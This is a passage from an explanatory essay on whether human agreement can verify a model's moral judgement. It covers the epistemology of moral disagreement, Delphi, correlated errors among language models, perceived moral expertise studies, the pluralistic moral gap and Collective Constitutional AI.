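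Still, the case of slavery suggests that agreement deserves more weight when it comes from the people an arrangement burdens. If night workers accept a rota as fair, that is better evidence than approval from people who don't work nights, because the night workers have a self-interested reason to object. Their acceptance isn't decisive, since people can learn from an early age to expect less than they deserve.

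### Disagreement between equals

On many questions there is no consensus to assess. Sarah McGrath, who also raised the puzzle about deferring to moral experts, argues that disagreement itself undermines people's claims to know the answers. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

1. If someone disagrees with you, and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are, you don't know that you are right.
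2. On controversial moral questions, such as abortion and the death penalty, we have no more reason to suspect those who disagree with us than to suspect ourselves.
3. So our controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge.

McGrath supports the first premise with a case in which you think a train leaves at a quarter past and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you learn that Alice used an old timetable, you can dismiss her view. If you have no such reason, you don't know when the train leaves. Cosker-Rowland adds that the reason has to be independent of the disagreement, so your memory of reading "quarter past" doesn't count.

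McGrath exempts from her scepticism beliefs that nearly everyone shares and beliefs on which the experts agree. But like Cholbi, she thinks people can't identify the experts in ethics. Her argument therefore counts against confident views about euthanasia but not against the belief that "it is wrong to burn a cat for fun".

Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that the argument would also rule out knowledge that people plainly have. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show with a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the others. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat. Vos Savant advised the contestant to switch to the remaining door. Many professors wrote in to say she was wrong, but switching does win two times in three. Decker and Groll think she knew this while the professors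 still disagreed. Cosker-Rowland replies that McGrath can allow further exceptions, including one for unanswered arguments, and that controversial moral beliefs still aren't knowledge.

The dispute over the game show died down after about 1,000 schools had tried the game and reported their results. People who disagree about euthanasia have no comparable experiment to run.

Sherman objects to the second premise. If everyone's moral judgement deserved equal weight, he would have to abandon his tentative view that human cloning is not inherently wrong and become highly confident of the opposite, because a large majority of Americans think it wrong. He argues that we can sometimes have good reason to think the other side is mistaken. McGrath herself accepts that opponents of slavery could reasonably suspect that money had distorted the judgement of people who profited from it. We can't independently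 check that money distorts moral judgement, but the suspicion is reasonable because money distorts judgement on other subjects. Sherman tentatively extends this reasoning to current disputes over gay marriage and equality between the sexes.

This suggests a better poll, which gives less weight to people whose views probably come from false beliefs or self-interest. But it is hard to agree on what counts as a distortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes research that found white Americans in the South more willing than those in the North to accept a violent response to an insult. The researchers traced this to settlers from herding societies, where a fierce reputation protected a man's cattle. John Doris and colleagues think such a disagreement could persist even if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well. Others reply that the people involved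 may not have reflected enough on their views. Philosophers also disagree about whether emotion distorts moral judgement or improves it, so a pollster who gives angry respondents less weight is taking a side.

### Models that learned from the voters

A language model's agreement with people is even weaker evidence, because the model learned from what people wrote. Early attempts to build moral advisers explicitly copied people's judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a program that learned from one medical ethicist's answers to sample cases and tried to predict her answers to new ones, but couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

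The Delphi experiment, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues first described in 2021, used the judgements of a crowd instead of a single ethicist. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly by educated crowd workers in the United States. Many people found its answers intuitive, and small changes to a situation affected it less than they affected earlier models. Delphi's agreement with educated Americans showed that it had learned their views, so treating its answers as further evidence for those views would count the same people twice.

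More recent models often agree with people, though not always for the same reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected human and model judgements on 500 short moral questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88–89% of the questions. Judges who called an everyday act wrong also had to select the moral principles involved, such as harm or promise-keeping. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles two judges both chose, divided by the number that either chose. The average overlap was 0.69 between these three models, 0.42 between the people, and 0.35 between people and a larger group of models. The models' reasons therefore differed from people's only a little more than people's reasons differed from one another's,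 while the three models' reasons were much more alike.

That resemblance can make an answer that several models share look more reliable than it is. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families, using questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

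That test treated the majority view of 100 people as the "right" answer, so it measured agreement with people. In forecasting, events supply the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. By the same formula, consulting all three is about as useful as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not reduce this correlation, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more correlated errors.

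None of these studies measured moral errors, which would require an agreed moral answer key. But models that learned from much the same text make similar mistakes about logic and future events, so it would be surprising if their moral mistakes were independent. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* points out that a model that picks up people's moral leanings may also reinforce them through its advice. People who have taken that advice for years would then be a less independent check on the next model.

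### Rating a model against an ethicist

People can also act as verifiers by rating moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to reports on the preprint, 900 people recruited online rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*). Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*).

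The word "perceived" in the title is accurate, because the raters had no way to find out whose advice was right and could only report how it seemed to them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that people reading quickly might reject an answer to which Appiah had given long and careful thought. Having many raters doesn't remove this worry. If most people prefer warm, fluent prose, that preference affects most of the ratings in the same way, and 900 ratings may contain little more information about moral quality than a few dozen would. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes to style an earlier result of this kind, in which the model was compared with undergraduates.

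The study does show that many people find a model's moral advice at least as good as a respected ethicist's. This is useful to know when building an advice service, because people act on advice they find convincing. For the same reason, a model with poor moral judgement could do more damage if it wrote well.

### Matching the spread of opinion

A model can give the majority's answer every time and still misrepresent what people think. If 55% of people find an act acceptable, a model that always calls it acceptable leaves out the other 45%'s view. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this mismatch on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, with an average of about 32 human verdicts each. The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares that judged the act acceptable.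 If 60% of people call something acceptable and 85% of a model's answers do, the gap is 0.25.

That was the average gap for the GPT models, which did best of the single models. Pooling answers from different models lowered it only to 0.22. The gap was small when people nearly all agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models when people were evenly divided, because the models usually settled on one verdict. The models also mentioned a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

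Some of the gap may come from the study's set-up. The people judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to hide which forum they came from. The people were also Reddit users who chose to comment. But the gap grows as people become more divided, as one would expect if the models had learned the usual answer to each type of question but not how many people reject it.

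Whether the gap is a fault depends on what the model is for. The model is clearly misleading as a guide to public opinion. Steady verdicts may be fine for someone who wants the right answer, since a perfect judge wouldn't call the same act acceptable 55% of the time. Russo and colleagues reduced the gap considerably by prompting models with values that people often mention on similar topics. That makes the models better at representing the forum's views, but those views could still be wrong. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more capable models differed more from the average American adult. The sample was small, and a larger one would likewise not show whether the models or the adults had better judgement.

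### Asking the public to write the principles

Developers can also collect the public's views before training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) asked 1,002 American adults for principles that a chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

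A simple majority vote would have let the largest group decide everything. The researchers instead used software that sorts people into groups by how they vote, and it found two. They then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and 95% of A and 50% of B support a statement. Overall support is 80%, but the score is only 0.475. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify. The researchers chose that cut-off to give the public's constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own.

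*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority that votes as a bloc large enough for the software to detect, but not one scattered across both groups. If a tenth of each group rejected a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.81 and pass, even if the people who rejected it were all the people it would harm.

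Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well in tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Drawing a conclusion without enough information is poor reasoning whatever one's moral views, so recognizing this improvement doesn't require a moral verifier.

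The procedure mainly supports the claim that the principles are legitimate. Huang and colleagues follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles people widely regard as fair, not for the true moral theory. Each participant could propose principles, and all votes counted equally, which gives the result more authority than a list written by a company's staff. That authority is limited because the participants all lived in the United States, though people elsewhere also use such models, and because the researchers chose the opening statements, removed some entries and reworded the winners as instructions.

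The evidence for a match is weaker. The constitution reflects what the participants endorsed, but the researchers did not directly measure whether the model followed it. In a test based on opinion polls, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Someone who wanted a neutral assistant might welcome that, but it means a model can sound less like the public because it follows principles the public chose.

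The participants also voted on each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. Nearly everyone might agree that an AI should help to keep people safe and that it should respect a confidence. The warehouse worker who has promised not to tell anyone about the brake checks needs to know which of these matters more, but the participants were not asked.
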